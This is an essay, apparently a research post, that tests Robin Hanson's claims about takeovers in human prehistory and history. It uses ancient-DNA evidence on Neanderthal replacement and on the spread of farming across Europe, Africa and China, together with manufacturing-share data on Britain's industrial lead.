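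Neanderthals and Denisovans contributed only a small share of the ancestry of people living today. Sümer and colleagues put the Neanderthal share in present-day non-Africans at 2% to 3%, and the Max Planck Society gives 1% to 2%. Denisovan ancestry is much less evenly distributed, at a few per cent among the peoples of New Guinea and Aboriginal Australians but well under 1% in mainland Asia.

Neanderthals may have made up more than 2% or 3% of the ancestors at the time of the mixing, because natural selection removed much of their DNA soon afterward. Large regions of the genome lost it entirely. Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024), in *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, found that most of this selection took place within about 100 generations.

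Geneticists date the mixing from the length of the pieces of Neanderthal DNA in a genome. A child of a Neanderthal and a modern human has whole Neanderthal chromosomes. In every later generation, matching chromosomes exchange segments, which breaks the Neanderthal DNA into shorter pieces. After *t* generations, the average piece is roughly 100/*t* centimorgans long, where a centimorgan is a stretch that such an exchange breaks about once in 100 generations. The average is 1.25 centimorgans after 80 generations, but only about 0.06 today, after about 1,600 generations. Pieces that short are hard to identify and measure, so a genome from soon after the mixing gives a much better date.

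Sümer and colleagues calculated that the people at Ranis lived 56 to 98 generations after the mixing with Neanderthals. Assuming 29 years per generation, they counted back from the radiocarbon date of one of the bones and dated the mixing to 45,000 to 49,000 years ago. Iasi and colleagues used 59 ancient and 275 present-day genomes and concluded that the mixing lasted from about 50,500 to 43,500 years ago. They also found that non-Africans share so many of the same pieces of Neanderthal DNA that nearly all of their Neanderthal ancestry must come from this one period. Every population with Denisovan ancestry also carries these shared pieces, so its ancestors must have mixed with Neanderthals before they mixed with Denisovans.

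### Was everyone descended from a few thousand people?

In 2008 Hanson offered more evidence for very unequal outcomes in this period. He wrote that humanity had apparently gone through a few bottlenecks in which "at most a few thousand individuals" gave rise to essentially everyone alive today.

The best-supported bottleneck occurred when people left Africa. *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data* reports a strong signal of it in all non-African groups, between 1,000 and 2,000 generations ago. The signal in African groups is weaker. Few people left, so their descendants had few ancestors, but far more people stayed behind and did not die out. A bottleneck caused by a small group moving away doesn't show that anyone took over.

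The figure of "a few thousand" is an estimate of effective population size, which is the number of breeding adults that an idealised, randomly mating population would need to have the same genetic diversity as the real one. The real population can be many times larger.

For earlier periods, even the evidence that a population was small is ambiguous. Each of us has two copies of the genome, and at any point along it the two copies trace back to a common ancestor. The more they differ there, the longer ago that ancestor lived. If many of these ancestors date from the same period, the simplest explanation is that few people were alive then. But two populations that separate for a long time and then merge can produce the same set of dates without any change in size.

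Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, found a way to distinguish the two histories. Both may give the same ancestors' dates overall, but the dates change along the genome in different patterns. Their program, cobraa, detects this difference. They ran it on one person from each of 26 present-day populations, and in every case a history with a split fitted better than one with a single population. The best fit has two populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 300,000 years ago, with roughly 80% of our ancestry from one and 20% from the other.

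The DNA from the 80% population is also much closer to that of Neanderthals and Denisovans. Cobraa did not use Neanderthal or Denisovan genomes, so this is good independent evidence that the split was real. The details are less certain, because the model allows only one split and one merger. *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa* allowed the populations to stay in contact and produced a rather different history.

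| | Isolation, then one merger | Long contact between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Populations separate | about 1.5 million years ago | about 1.7 million years ago |
| Contact after the split | none before the merger | continuous until about 500,000 years ago |
| Final mixing | about 300,000 years ago | about 120,000 and 100,000 years ago |
| Contribution of the second population | about 20% | 70% for ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa, 50% for everyone else |

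The model with one merger does contain a severe bottleneck, in the 80% population just after the split, and Cousins and colleagues could not get a comparable fit without it. But other methods are prone to errors at such ages. For instance, *Dating genomic variants* finds an even older apparent bottleneck and attributes it to inaccurate dates.

So Hanson's statement is roughly right for the founders of non-African populations, but doubtful for humanity as a whole. If either model is correct, our ancestors in Africa came from at least two populations that had been separated for a very long time, and both contributed substantially.

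### Why the other humans disappeared

Modern humans did not need a large advantage to replace the Neanderthals. Suppose they started as 1% of a region's people and ended as 99%. The ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals would have risen from 1:99 to 99:1, or nearly 10,000-fold. The two groups overlapped in Europe for at least 5,000 years, or about 170 generations. Over that time, the ratio would have had to grow by only about 5.5% per generation. Slightly better child survival could have been enough, and such a small difference would be very hard to see in bones or tools.

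The replacement of Neanderthals would most resemble other takeovers by an innovation if **culture** explained it. But Neanderthals made complicated tools too, and may have inherited the cultural ratchet from ancestors they shared with us. Archaeologists still dispute which European toolkits from 50,000 to 40,000 years ago belonged to Neanderthals and which to modern humans. The distinctive blades from Ranis, for example, turned out only recently to be the work of modern humans. Tools that experts can't assign to one group or the other are poor evidence of a big technological gap.

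Connections between groups may have made the difference. Ancient Origins' *Study Rules Out Climate and Competition as Sole Causes of Neanderthal Extinction* describes a study that adapted models from conservation biology to Europe between 60,000 and 35,000 years ago. It found that neither climate nor competition alone could explain the extinction. According to SciTechDaily, *Homo sapiens* seem to have had stronger links between groups, which helped them survive when conditions changed. A well-connected population can also accumulate more skills, because more people are inventing things for the rest to copy. This means a larger *g* in the earlier formula. But the networks are inferred from a model of where people could have lived, which doesn't show whom they actually visited.

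**Numbers** probably mattered in any case, because there were so few Neanderthals. In the two best genomes from Ranis and Zlatý kůň, the copies inherited from each parent differ at 7 or 8 sites in every 10,000. In Neanderthal genomes they differ at only about 2, a sign that the population was small for a long time. The University of Tübingen's *Europe's Late Neanderthals descended from a single population* (2026) reports that the last Neanderthals in Europe had little genetic diversity after a major population turnover. Live Science's *Major disruption in Neanderthal history* (2026) dates the crisis to about 65,000 years ago, before the main dispersal from Africa. This evidence comes from mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to child and so records just one line of descent, but it suggests that the Neanderthals were vulnerable before most of their competitors arrived.

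Steady immigration could have absorbed the small Neanderthal population without conflict. In a model by Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, which IFLScience describes, *Homo sapiens* arrive repeatedly and dilute the Neanderthal genes. If newcomers replace 2% of a population's ancestry each generation, the original inhabitants' share falls to 2% after 194 generations, or about 5,600 years.

That would match today's ancestry share, but it fits poorly with the dates of the mixing. If Europeans had gradually absorbed the last Neanderthals in Europe, they should now have more Neanderthal ancestry than other non-Africans. But nearly all of Europeans' Neanderthal ancestry comes from the earlier period of mixing that they share with other non-Africans, and *Our Tangled Family Tree* cites estimates that East Asians have 8% to 20% more Neanderthal ancestry than Europeans. Absorption could still have happened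 locally. A man who lived in Romania about 40,000 years ago probably had a Neanderthal ancestor within the previous 20 generations, but his population left hardly any descendants.

In BBC Science Focus' *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer suggests interbreeding played a different role. In his view, late Neanderthals were losing fertile people to *Homo sapiens* groups and getting none back. A few such losses in each generation could ruin a small group while adding almost nothing to the ancestry of a large one.

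Climate surely made life harder for some Neanderthals. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* describes small groups in southern Spain about 37,000 years ago, a few thousand years after a huge volcanic eruption in Italy disrupted food supplies around the Mediterranean. But Neanderthals had survived several hundred thousand years of ice ages, so climate alone doesn't explain why they disappeared when they did. More plausibly, it added to the strain on groups that were also losing land to newcomers.

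Chance alone would have been too slow to replace Neanderthals in a single mixed population. With 3,000 breeding adults, half of them Neanderthals, one group's version of a gene would take an average of about 8,300 generations to replace the other's, by the standard equations for random genetic drift. That is nearly 50 times the 170 generations of overlap. Chance works much faster on separate bands of a few dozen people, any of which could die out in a bad winter. It may well explain why the people of Ranis vanished and their relatives elsewhere did not, but it is a poor explanation for why Neanderthals disappeared everywhere from Spain to Siberia within a few thousand years.

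Modern humans therefore most likely replaced other humans because their population grew modestly faster and the others were already scarce. We don't know how much of that growth advantage was cultural.

### How complete the takeover was

*Homo sapiens* is the only human species left, so at the level of species the takeover was total. Outside Africa, people get 1% to 3% of their ancestry from Neanderthals, so by that measure replacement was 97% to 99% complete, and somewhat less where people also have Denisovan ancestors. Within Africa, mixture was much greater than with any Neanderthal group, because both of the populations that merged to form our species contributed a large share of its ancestry.

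The winners outside Africa were also a much smaller group than a species. They descended from one population that had mixed with Neanderthals, and even some of its early branches died out. The people of Ranis, for example, were modern humans but have no living descendants.

The replacement of the Neanderthals is harder to describe as a takeover by the first people to have cumulative culture. If cumulative culture began before the Neanderthal line split from ours, both groups competing 45,000 years ago had inherited it. If it began later, or if the two lines developed it separately, *Homo sapiens* may have had a better version. The stone tools are not enough to determine which of these happened.

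This outcome fits poorly with Hanson's explanation of why takeovers became less complete. The species barrier between *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals was weaker than the one between humans and chimpanzees. Neanderthals could have children with the newcomers and were intelligent enough to learn at least some of their techniques. On Hanson's account, this spread of genes and techniques should have let many Neanderthals avoid being replaced. But it may have been too slow. Five thousand years is a short time for scattered groups to catch up if they rarely met the newcomers and shared no language with them, and a growth advantage of a few per cent per generation would have let the newcomers replace them first.

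## Farming: many origins, and spread by migration and by copying

People began farming many times, whereas life has a single surviving origin. In *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014) count at least 11 regions in the Old and New Worlds where people domesticated plants or animals independently, and mention several more candidates. Most of these beginnings fall into two periods, from about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago, when the last ice age was ending, and from about 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. People in both the Old World and the Americas domesticated plants in the earlier period.

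The exact number of independent origins is partly a matter of judgement, because people who domesticated a local plant may have got the idea from neighbours who already farmed, which is hard to tell apart from an independent start. But borrowing can't explain why farming began on both sides of the Atlantic.

Even within one centre, it is hard to say who farmed first. Wild wheat, barley and rice drop their seeds when ripe, while domesticated forms keep them until harvest. This trait took roughly 2,000 to 4,000 years to become standard, and for many centuries people sowed and harvested plants that still looked wild. Larson and colleagues think it likely that people in different parts of the same centre began growing the same crop separately, and that the plants later interbred. Some other crops probably changed faster. People in the Americas had a squash without bitter flesh within about 800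 years of the first signs of its domestication, perhaps because a farmer can taste a squash and save the seeds of the best one.

All this limited what any one group of first farmers could gain. If one region began to farm 4,000 years before another, its population would have grown about 22-fold before the other started, at Hanson's doubling time of 900 years. Even that lead would not have displaced anyone across an ocean. The people there had thousands of years to invent farming for themselves, and in several places they did.

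### Hanson's estimate and how to test it

In *History of Transition Inequality*, Hanson estimated that when farmers invaded land where foragers lived in Europe, Africa and Bali, the invaders contributed about 20–50% of the later population, and the rest descended from the previous locals. He thought the locals had learned the invaders' techniques fast enough to survive. He therefore considered the first farmers' advantage real but much less overwhelming than in earlier transitions.

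This was a reasonable view for Europe in 2008. Early work on mitochondrial DNA also pointed to a large contribution from local foragers (LaPolice, Williams and Huber 2025, *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*). Geneticists have since learned to read whole genomes from old bones, so they can compare the people who lived in a place before and after farming arrived.

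The principle is simple. Suppose that 80% of farmers' copies of some gene are of one version, compared with 20% of foragers' copies. In a later village the figure is 65%. If the villagers descend only from those two groups, and nothing else has changed the frequencies, the farmers' ancestry share is

(65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 75%.

Gene frequencies also change by chance, so geneticists use hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome rather than one gene. The standard program, qpAdm, compares how closely the villagers and their proposed ancestors are related to several outside populations. It estimates each ancestral group's share, with a margin of error, and tests whether the proposed mixture can explain the data.

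The populations proposed as ancestors are only stand-ins for the real ones. For example, *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers* (Feldman, Fernández-Domínguez and colleagues, 2019) models a 15,000-year-old forager from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, as about half Levantine farmer and half western European forager. Both populations lived thousands of years after him, so the result means he was genetically intermediate between them and doesn't identify his actual ancestors.

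### The first farmers of the Near East

Near Eastern farming began among different local peoples, not with one people who then replaced their neighbours. *Genomic insights into the origin of farming in the ancient Near East* (Lazaridis, 2016) reported DNA from 44 people who lived between about 14,000 and 3,400 years ago. The first farmers of the southern Levant, in today's Israel and Jordan, were genetically very different from those of the Zagros Mountains in Iran, and each group descended from local foragers. The differences shrank later, as these populations mixed with each other and with farmers related to those of Anatolia.

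Central Anatolia is a good place to look for copying because farming began there somewhat later than in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the Levant to the Zagros. People were farming in the Fertile Crescent as early as 12,000 to 11,000 years ago, and in central Anatolia by about 10,300 years ago. If migrants had brought farming, the region's ancestry should have changed. Feldman and colleagues compared a 15,000-year-old forager from central Anatolia with five early farmers from Boncuklu, a village in the same region. The farmers got about 90% of their ancestry (standard error 4 percentage points) from a population related to the forager, and the other 10% from a population related to early farmers in Iran. Some 2,000 years later, people in the region still got more than three quarters of their ancestry from these first local farmers.

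The comparison depends on a single forager, but he was genetically close to the farmers even though he lived about 5,000 years before them. This suggests that the foragers of central Anatolia took up farming themselves and were not replaced. They were like the hill people who learn to farm after 900 years and so stop losing ground to the valley.

Relatives of these Anatolian farmers spread west into Europe, while farmers related to those of the Levant spread into East Africa and farmers related to those of Iran spread north into the Eurasian steppe. So the people who took over most of Europe probably came from a population that had itself been late to farming, but whose lead over the foragers to the west was enough.

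### Europe

In most of Europe, incoming farmers replaced far more of the population than Hanson had estimated. His estimate implies that 20–50% of later ancestry came from the farmers. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) estimates from ancient genomes that 70–100% of ancestry changed between about 8,500 and 6,000 years ago.

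The farmers advanced at about 1 kilometre per year, with estimates ranging from about 0.6 to 1.3. At 1 kilometre per year, farming takes about 3,000 years to spread 3,000 kilometres. Archaeologists estimate the speed by plotting the radiocarbon date of the earliest farming at each site against the site's distance from the Near East.

No organised invasion is necessary to produce such a front. In the simplest mathematical model, people multiply and move around at random, and the edge of the settled area advances at

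*v* = 2√(*rD*),

where *r* is the population's growth rate when land is plentiful and *D* measures how far people move. With growth of 3% a year, a common assumption for early farmers, a speed of 1 kilometre per year requires a *D* of about 8.3 square kilometres per year. That corresponds to a typical shift of about 20 kilometres along the line of advance in a 25-year generation. Ordinary moves to marry or to find new fields could add up to that.

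A population growing by 3% a year doubles every 23 years, nearly 40 times as fast as the average for the whole farming era, when doubling took about 900 years. The two rates are compatible because the long-term average includes all the places where the land was already full. Models often assume that farmers can live about 20 times as densely as foragers. Starting from the foragers' density, farmers growing at 3% a year would reach that level in about a century, so foragers in the path of the front had much less time than the thousands of years that the average rate might suggest.

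### How much was copying?

Earlier researchers used the speed of the front to estimate how many foragers learned to farm, since each convert adds a farmer without anyone being born or moving. Their estimates of the converts' contribution ranged from none to about 40% of the speed. LaPolice and colleagues narrowed the range by requiring a model to reproduce both the speed and the ancestry of the people living behind the front.

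One model of farming's spread began with a strip of land 3,000 kilometres long. Farmers occupied the first 200 kilometres, and foragers lived on the rest at a twentieth of the farmers' density. Both groups multiplied and spread, and foragers could learn farming from farmers nearby. The model tracked farmers with farmer ancestry, farmers with forager ancestry and the remaining foragers. Even a modest learning rate of about 0.1 per generation was enough to bring the share of farmers with farmer ancestry below half of the final population.

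The main model followed individual people on a two-dimensional map. Each year, every person moved a random distance, with a standard deviation of 5 kilometres both east–west and north–south, a figure the team chose because it gave roughly the right speed. People aged, competed for resources, had children and died. A forager's chance of becoming a farmer in a given year depended on the learning rate and the proportion of farmers nearby. Each person also had a simulated chromosome pair with 494 markers, which all started as "farmer" or "forager" and were shuffled as they passed to children.

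The researchers compared the results with ancestry estimates from 618 Europeans who lived between about 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. They left out people with more than 5% steppe ancestry, because it came from later migrations. Among the rest, the share of ancestry from farmers fell by about 7.6 percentage points per 1,000 kilometres from Anatolia. Distance explained only a little over a third of the variation, so local circumstances mattered a great deal.

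The best fit was a learning rate of about 0.001 per year, meaning that about one farmer in a thousand at the edge of the advance converted a forager each year. A farmer who spent 30 adult years there would have had about a 3% chance of converting one. Copying made the front advance only about 0.5% faster than it would have through migration alone.

A simple calculation shows how copying can greatly change ancestry while hardly changing the speed of the spread. If the 3,000 kilometres are divided into 30 steps of 100 kilometres, and some fraction of the settlers' ancestry at each step comes from new local recruits, the original farmers' share shrinks at every step. The recruits' descendants multiply and move on with everybody else.

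| Local ancestry added at each step | Original farmers' share after 30 steps |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

At 10% per step, nine tenths of the settlers' ancestry comes from people who were already farming at the previous step. Migration accounts for nearly all of the advance, but the people who reach the Atlantic have almost no Anatolian ancestry. The actual decline in Anatolian ancestry with distance across Europe is close to that in the first row.

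The estimate stayed between about 0.0007 and 0.0011 on several different maps, including some with mountain barriers and faster travel along rivers and coasts. That range is much wider than the statistical margin for any one map. The estimate was slightly higher for the south than for the north. It was 0.0007 for people from the earliest period and 0.0013 for those from the latest, probably because surviving foragers kept joining farming communities after the front had passed.

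The model can't distinguish learning from intermarriage, because a version with no learning, in which 98.4% of matings took place within each group, produced a similar pattern of ancestry. It also can't show whether foragers chose to join the farmers or had to. Nobody knows how far people moved in prehistory, so the step length is an inference from the speed of the front. But *The ancient cline of haplogroup K* uses different evidence, a mitochondrial lineage that was most common in the Near East and almost absent among European foragers, and also concludes that the transition in Europe was mainly a migration.

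In the same simulations, migration drove the spread of farming over a wide range of learning rates, yet local ancestry survived almost everywhere except near the starting point. LaPolice and colleagues therefore warn that unchanged ancestry doesn't prove that ideas spread without people. In central Anatolia, a few migrants could have started the process, and their descendants could have recruited so many locals that little of the migrants' ancestry remained. How farming spread matters much less for the question of who gained, because on either account the descendants of the local foragers ended up with nearly all of the farmland.

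### Where Europe's foragers lasted

Much more forager ancestry survived in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse, in today's Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. Olalde and colleagues assembled genomes from 112 people who lived in this wider area between about 10,500 and 3,700 years ago. Farmers settled the fertile soils to the south about 7,500 years ago, but for most of the next 3,000 years, communities along the rivers and coast still got about half of their ancestry from local foragers.

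Early on, people's ancestry there varied widely. At one site, a mother and daughter who lived around 6,000 years ago had only forager ancestry, while others in the region got more than half of their ancestry from farmers. The population later settled at about 40–50% forager ancestry, though one small group, probably recent arrivals from the southeast, had only about 20%.

The mixing also differed by sex. All 43 men from the early and middle farming period whose Y chromosomes could be classified had types common among foragers, but 50 of 71 maternal lineages probably came from farmers. The simplest explanation is that forager communities took in women from farming communities, who may have brought knowledge of farming with them. The locals kept fishing and hunting while adding some crops and animals, and for a long time they had no need to choose between the two ways of life.

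Foragers also survived in other parts of northern Europe. Farming came late to the Baltic, and people with mostly Anatolian ancestry never had much impact on parts of its coast. In Scandinavia, foragers without any farmer ancestry lived alongside farmers until about 5,000 years ago. Some northern communities took up farming and then went back to hunting, gathering and fishing.

### North-West Africa

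In Morocco, copying and displacement happened side by side. Simões, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant*, studied people from Kaf Taht el-Ghar, a cave near the Strait of Gibraltar, where farming appeared about 7,400 years ago. These people got about 82% of their ancestry from European farmers, who themselves had a little European forager ancestry, and about 18% from local North Africans. Farmers most likely crossed over from Iberia.

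At Ifri n'Amr o'Moussa, further inland, people also grew cereals and made similar pottery, but they descended almost entirely from foragers who had lived in the region for at least 8,000 years. They coexisted with the immigrant farmers for at least 300 years and adopted much of their way of life with little intermarriage. Simões and colleagues found no European ancestry among them. In *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb*, Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and detected about 5% and 10% European ancestry in two slightly later individuals. Even so, this is about as clear a case of copying as ancient DNA can provide.

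Locals who had copied farming and avoided replacement by one group of food producers could still be partly replaced by a later one. Within another thousand years, people with Levantine ancestry appeared in Morocco, probably as part of a spread of herding across North Africa. At Skhirat-Rouazi, on the Atlantic coast, they contributed about half to three quarters of the population's ancestry, depending on the model.

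Further east, in Tunisia, local ancestry survived better. At Doukanet el Khoutifa, the two people with the most local ancestry, one of them dated to about 7,000 years ago, got about 92% of their ancestry from Maghrebi foragers and 8% from European farmers. The ancestry of three others from the site fits a model of about 76% local and 24% Levantine. The inhabitants seem to have adopted only the part of the new economy that suited them. They kept goats, sheep and cattle, but archaeologists have found no domesticated plants there, and people still ate large numbers of land snails, as their ancestors had.

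### Sub-Saharan Africa and China

The Bantu expansion was the largest spread of farming south of the Sahara. Over several thousand years, speakers of related languages moved from the borderlands of Nigeria and Cameroon across much of central, eastern and southern Africa. Most researchers think that large numbers of people moved with the languages. These migrants absorbed very different amounts of forager ancestry in different places, so Hanson's single range for Africa is doubtful even without considering Morocco and Tunisia. His figure for Bali may be right, but one island is weak evidence for the general pattern.

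Northern China resembles the Near East more than Europe. In *Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared the genomes of three people from Donghulin, near Beijing, with those of later millet farmers who lived to the northwest. The Donghulin people lived between about 11,000 and 9,200 years ago and left the earliest known charred millet grains. The millet farmers lived between about 7,900 and 7,300 years ago.

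Bone chemistry shows how much the diet changed between the Donghulin people and the later farmers. Millet has a higher proportion of the heavy isotope carbon-13 than most other plants in the region, and eating a lot of it raises the proportion in people's bones. The bones show that plants of this kind contributed only moderately to the Donghulin people's diet but made up a very large part of the later farmers' diet.

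The genomes changed much less. Farmers at Dengcaogouliang, one of the two later sites, had no clear ancestry from elsewhere. Those at Sitai, the other, had 70–80% local ancestry, with the rest related to people from Mongolia and around Lake Baikal. So one regional population apparently began using millet and gradually came to depend on it, though the sample is small. It is also uncertain when millet was domesticated, but neither proposed date implies an invasion. Yang and colleagues think the Donghulin grains were already domesticated or becoming so, while *Unravelling domestication* dates the relevant evolutionary changes in Chinese millets to around 6,500 years ago.

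Migration became important once millet farming was well established. Earlier genetic studies, summarised by Yang and colleagues, found that ancestry from Yellow River farmers spread onto the Tibetan Plateau, northeast into the West Liao River region and south towards the Yangtze. As in the Near East, local people developed farming, and their descendants then helped to spread it.

### Why some foragers kept their place

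The difference in population density explains much of the replacement in Europe. If farmers can live 20 times as densely as foragers, locals who take up farming only after the farmers have filled the land will make up less than 5% of the combined population. If the same locals join at the start, when the two groups are equally numerous, their descendants can make up half of the later population. A delay of a few generations therefore greatly reduced the locals' share.

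This disadvantage was smaller where foragers were numerous or farmers were few. Lipson and colleagues suggest that both conditions helped local ancestry survive in Tunisia. Genomes from Tunisia have fewer long stretches that are identical on both copies of a chromosome than genomes from Morocco, which points to a larger local population. Fewer farmers may have come because the land was less suitable for crops.

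Poor land slowed farmers elsewhere too. Near Eastern crops did badly in the cold, wet north of Europe. In simulations by LaPolice and colleagues, a slower advance left more forager ancestry. The Rhine–Meuse wetlands were poorly suited to the farmers' usual methods and had plenty of fish and game, so the locals had more time and less reason to change.

It is harder to judge how difficult farming was to learn. A forager had to acquire seed or animals, know when to sow, and save enough grain to sow the next year. People in the original centres developed such habits over thousands of years. Foragers in central Europe met the whole system at once and had perhaps a century to learn it before farmers filled the area, though they did not have to domesticate the plants and animals themselves. The people of Ifri n'Amr o'Moussa learned from immigrants how to grow cereals within a few centuries, so foragers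 clearly could learn to farm. Learning was presumably easier still where farming came with animals that people could add to their existing way of life, as in Tunisia.

Social separation may have done more than the difficulty of farming to keep foragers from taking it up. In parts of France and Scandinavia, some foragers with no farmer ancestry lived at the same time as farmers nearby. At the Iron Gates, a gorge on the Danube, the two groups lived side by side for centuries and hardly mixed. If foragers and farmers rarely intermarried or worked together, knowledge that takes years to pass on would have spread slowly.

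Disease is another possible cause. Farming increased the spread of disease, and newcomers may have carried infections that foragers had never met. But foragers survived for centuries near farmers on the Danube, along the Rhine and in Morocco, so contact was not always disastrous. Disease may still have mattered in particular places, but we can't tell from changes in ancestry alone, because losing half a population to infection can change ancestry in much the same way as newcomers slowly outnumbering it.

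### The steppe migrations

The early farmers later lost what they had gained in Europe. Between about 5,000 and 4,500 years ago, people with ancestry from herders of the steppe grasslands north of the Black and Caspian Seas spread across much of the continent. Archaeologists associate them first with Corded Ware and later with Bell Beaker pottery.

At first, even this migration largely bypassed the Rhine–Meuse wetlands. The locals again copied, adopting Corded Ware pottery but not the burials that went with it elsewhere. Olalde and colleagues studied three people from these settlements. One had no steppe ancestry, and the other two had only 12–16% of their ancestry from Corded Ware groups.

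The protection that copying had given the local population did not last. After about 4,500 years ago, people in the same region who used Bell Beaker pottery had 82–87% of their ancestry from newcomers. The change may have taken several centuries, and this time the newcomers included both women and men. Related groups crossed to Britain and replaced 90–100% of the existing population's ancestry. By the Early Bronze Age, Britain's earlier farmers accounted for at most about 8% of the ancestry there, and possibly none.

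The Rhine–Meuse people contributed more ancestry to Britain's later population than the British farmers did. The Beaker users who settled in Britain got about 12–19% of their ancestry from the old Rhine–Meuse population, which was nearly half forager by ancestry. Roughly 5–9% of the settlers' ancestry therefore came from foragers through that population, which may be more than Britain's own farmers contributed. Farming early evidently did little to increase a group's long-term share of ancestry in Britain.

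Some Anatolian ancestry survived these replacements, because the newcomers had picked it up on the way. But the replacements show that displacement on this scale can happen between peoples who already produce their own food. The British farmers were thousands of years past the transition to farming when they were replaced. The causes of their collapse are still unknown.

The later migrations also make people alive today an unreliable basis for estimating the first farmers' gain. If farmers replaced 80% of a population, and newcomers without farmer ancestry later replaced half of the resulting population, the farmers' share would fall to 40%. That is within Hanson's 20–50%, although the original takeover was much more complete.

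### Does the low estimate survive?

Few of the places with ancient genomes fall inside Hanson's range. The table gives the share of ancestry that came from incoming food producers after farming or herding arrived.

| Place | Share from incoming food producers |
|---|---|
| Central Anatolia | about 10% |
| Most of Europe | 70–100% |
| Rhine–Meuse wetlands | about 50–60% |
| Kaf Taht el-Ghar, Morocco | about 82% |
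| Ifri n'Amr o'Moussa, Morocco | 0–10% |
| Doukanet el Khoutifa, Tunisia | about 8% to 24% |
| Dengcaogouliang, northern China | none detected |

Hanson's view that farming had no overwhelming winner holds up well for the world as a whole. Farmers replaced or absorbed nearly all foragers, but they came from many unrelated populations, and no single centre supplied most of the world's later people. His explanation needs changing, because he stressed that locals learned from invaders, while much of the equality between continents came from distance and independent invention. The early farmers of the Near East had no chance to displace the people of the Americas before regular contact across the oceans, so we can't infer from the outcome that they would have failed.

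The low estimate is not generally right for single regions. Foragers in the original centres usually became farmers themselves, and some foragers elsewhere successfully copied farming. But across most of Europe, incoming farmers replaced at least 70% of the existing ancestry. That is less complete than the replacement of the Neanderthals, but much closer to a takeover than Hanson thought.

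## Industry: Britain's lead in Europe, and Europe's lead over the world

Farming took about 3,000 years to spread across Europe. Industry began in Britain around 1760 and had reached the Continent and the United States by about 1840. Britain could not have displaced its neighbours as farmers had displaced foragers, because the land was already full of farmers and craftsmen, and eighty years is only about three generations. The gains from industry were mostly in production, income and power, so how unequal this transition looks depends on what we count even more than it did for farming.

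Hanson thought Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained considerably more on outsiders. The figures support his claim about Western Europe and outsiders. His claim about Britain is roughly right for 1913 but wrong for 1860.

### Britain's share at its peak

The economic historian Paul Bairoch published the standard estimates of world manufacturing in 1982. They include handicrafts, which is why China and India have such large shares in 1750. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these percentages of the world total, which match Bairoch's.

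| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| France | 4.0 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Europe, including Britain and Russia | 23.2 | 28.1 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

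Britain made about 10% of Europe's manufactures (excluding Russia's) in 1750 and 43% in 1860. The ratio of its output to that of the other countries combined rose about 6.5-fold. By 1900 its share had fallen to 35%.

For later years, *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (kwharbaugh, 2005) copies tables from Paul Kennedy's book of the same name. Germany had overtaken Britain by 1913, with 14.8% of world manufacturing to Britain's 13.6%. For every 100 units that Germany and France produced together, Britain produced 28 in 1750, 155 in 1860, 65 in 1913 and 63 in 1938. By 1938 Britain had lost most of what it had gained on these two rivals, but its output relative to theirs was still more than twice the 1750 level.

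Britain's peak share of world industrial production is uncertain. A table from Fordham University gives 31.8% in 1870, while Bairoch's maximum is 22.9%, presumably because the two series cover different kinds of work. Both give Britain about 14% in 1913.

Britain's share of world output was always much smaller than its share of world manufacturing. *Britain, China, and the Irrelevance of Stage Theories* (McCloskey, 2009) prints the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of British income and population. Dividing them by Maddison's world totals gives Britain's shares of each.

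| Year | Share of world population | Share of world output | Income per head (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1,250 |
| 1820 | 2.0% | 5.2% | 1,706 |
| 1870 | 2.5% | 9.0% | 3,190 |
| 1913 | 2.5% | 8.2% | 4,927 |
| 2001 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 20,127 |

Over three centuries, Britain's share of world output tripled and then fell almost back to where it started, while its income per head rose sixteenfold.

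### How the neighbours caught up

Parliament tried to keep the new methods at home by forbidding skilled artisans to emigrate until 1824 and restricting the export of machinery until 1843. Neither restriction worked well, because people could carry designs in their heads. Samuel Slater, who had learned Arkwright's methods of cotton spinning as an apprentice in Derbyshire, left for the United States in 1789 and soon had similar machines running in Rhode Island.

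Copying was slow for reasons besides the law. McCloskey cites the historian John Harris, who studied how furnace methods for iron and glass passed from Britain to France between 1710 and 1800. Much of what furnace workers knew was tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can hardly write down, like how to ride a bicycle. Rivals could therefore fail even with the drawings, and had a better chance if they hired the workers.

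Bairoch's estimates of manufacturing per head show how long other countries lagged behind Britain. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* prints them as an index where Britain in 1900 is 100. Britain reached 25 in 1830, and the last column shows when other countries reached that level.

| Country | 1860 | 1913 | Reached Britain's 1830 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 64 | 115 | 1830 |
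| Belgium | 28 | 88 | between 1830 and 1860 |
| United States | 21 | 126 | between 1860 and 1880 |
| France | 20 | 59 | between 1860 and 1880 |
| Germany | 15 | 85 | about 1880 |
| Italy | 10 | 26 | between 1900 and 1913 |
| Russia | 8 | 20 | not by 1913 |

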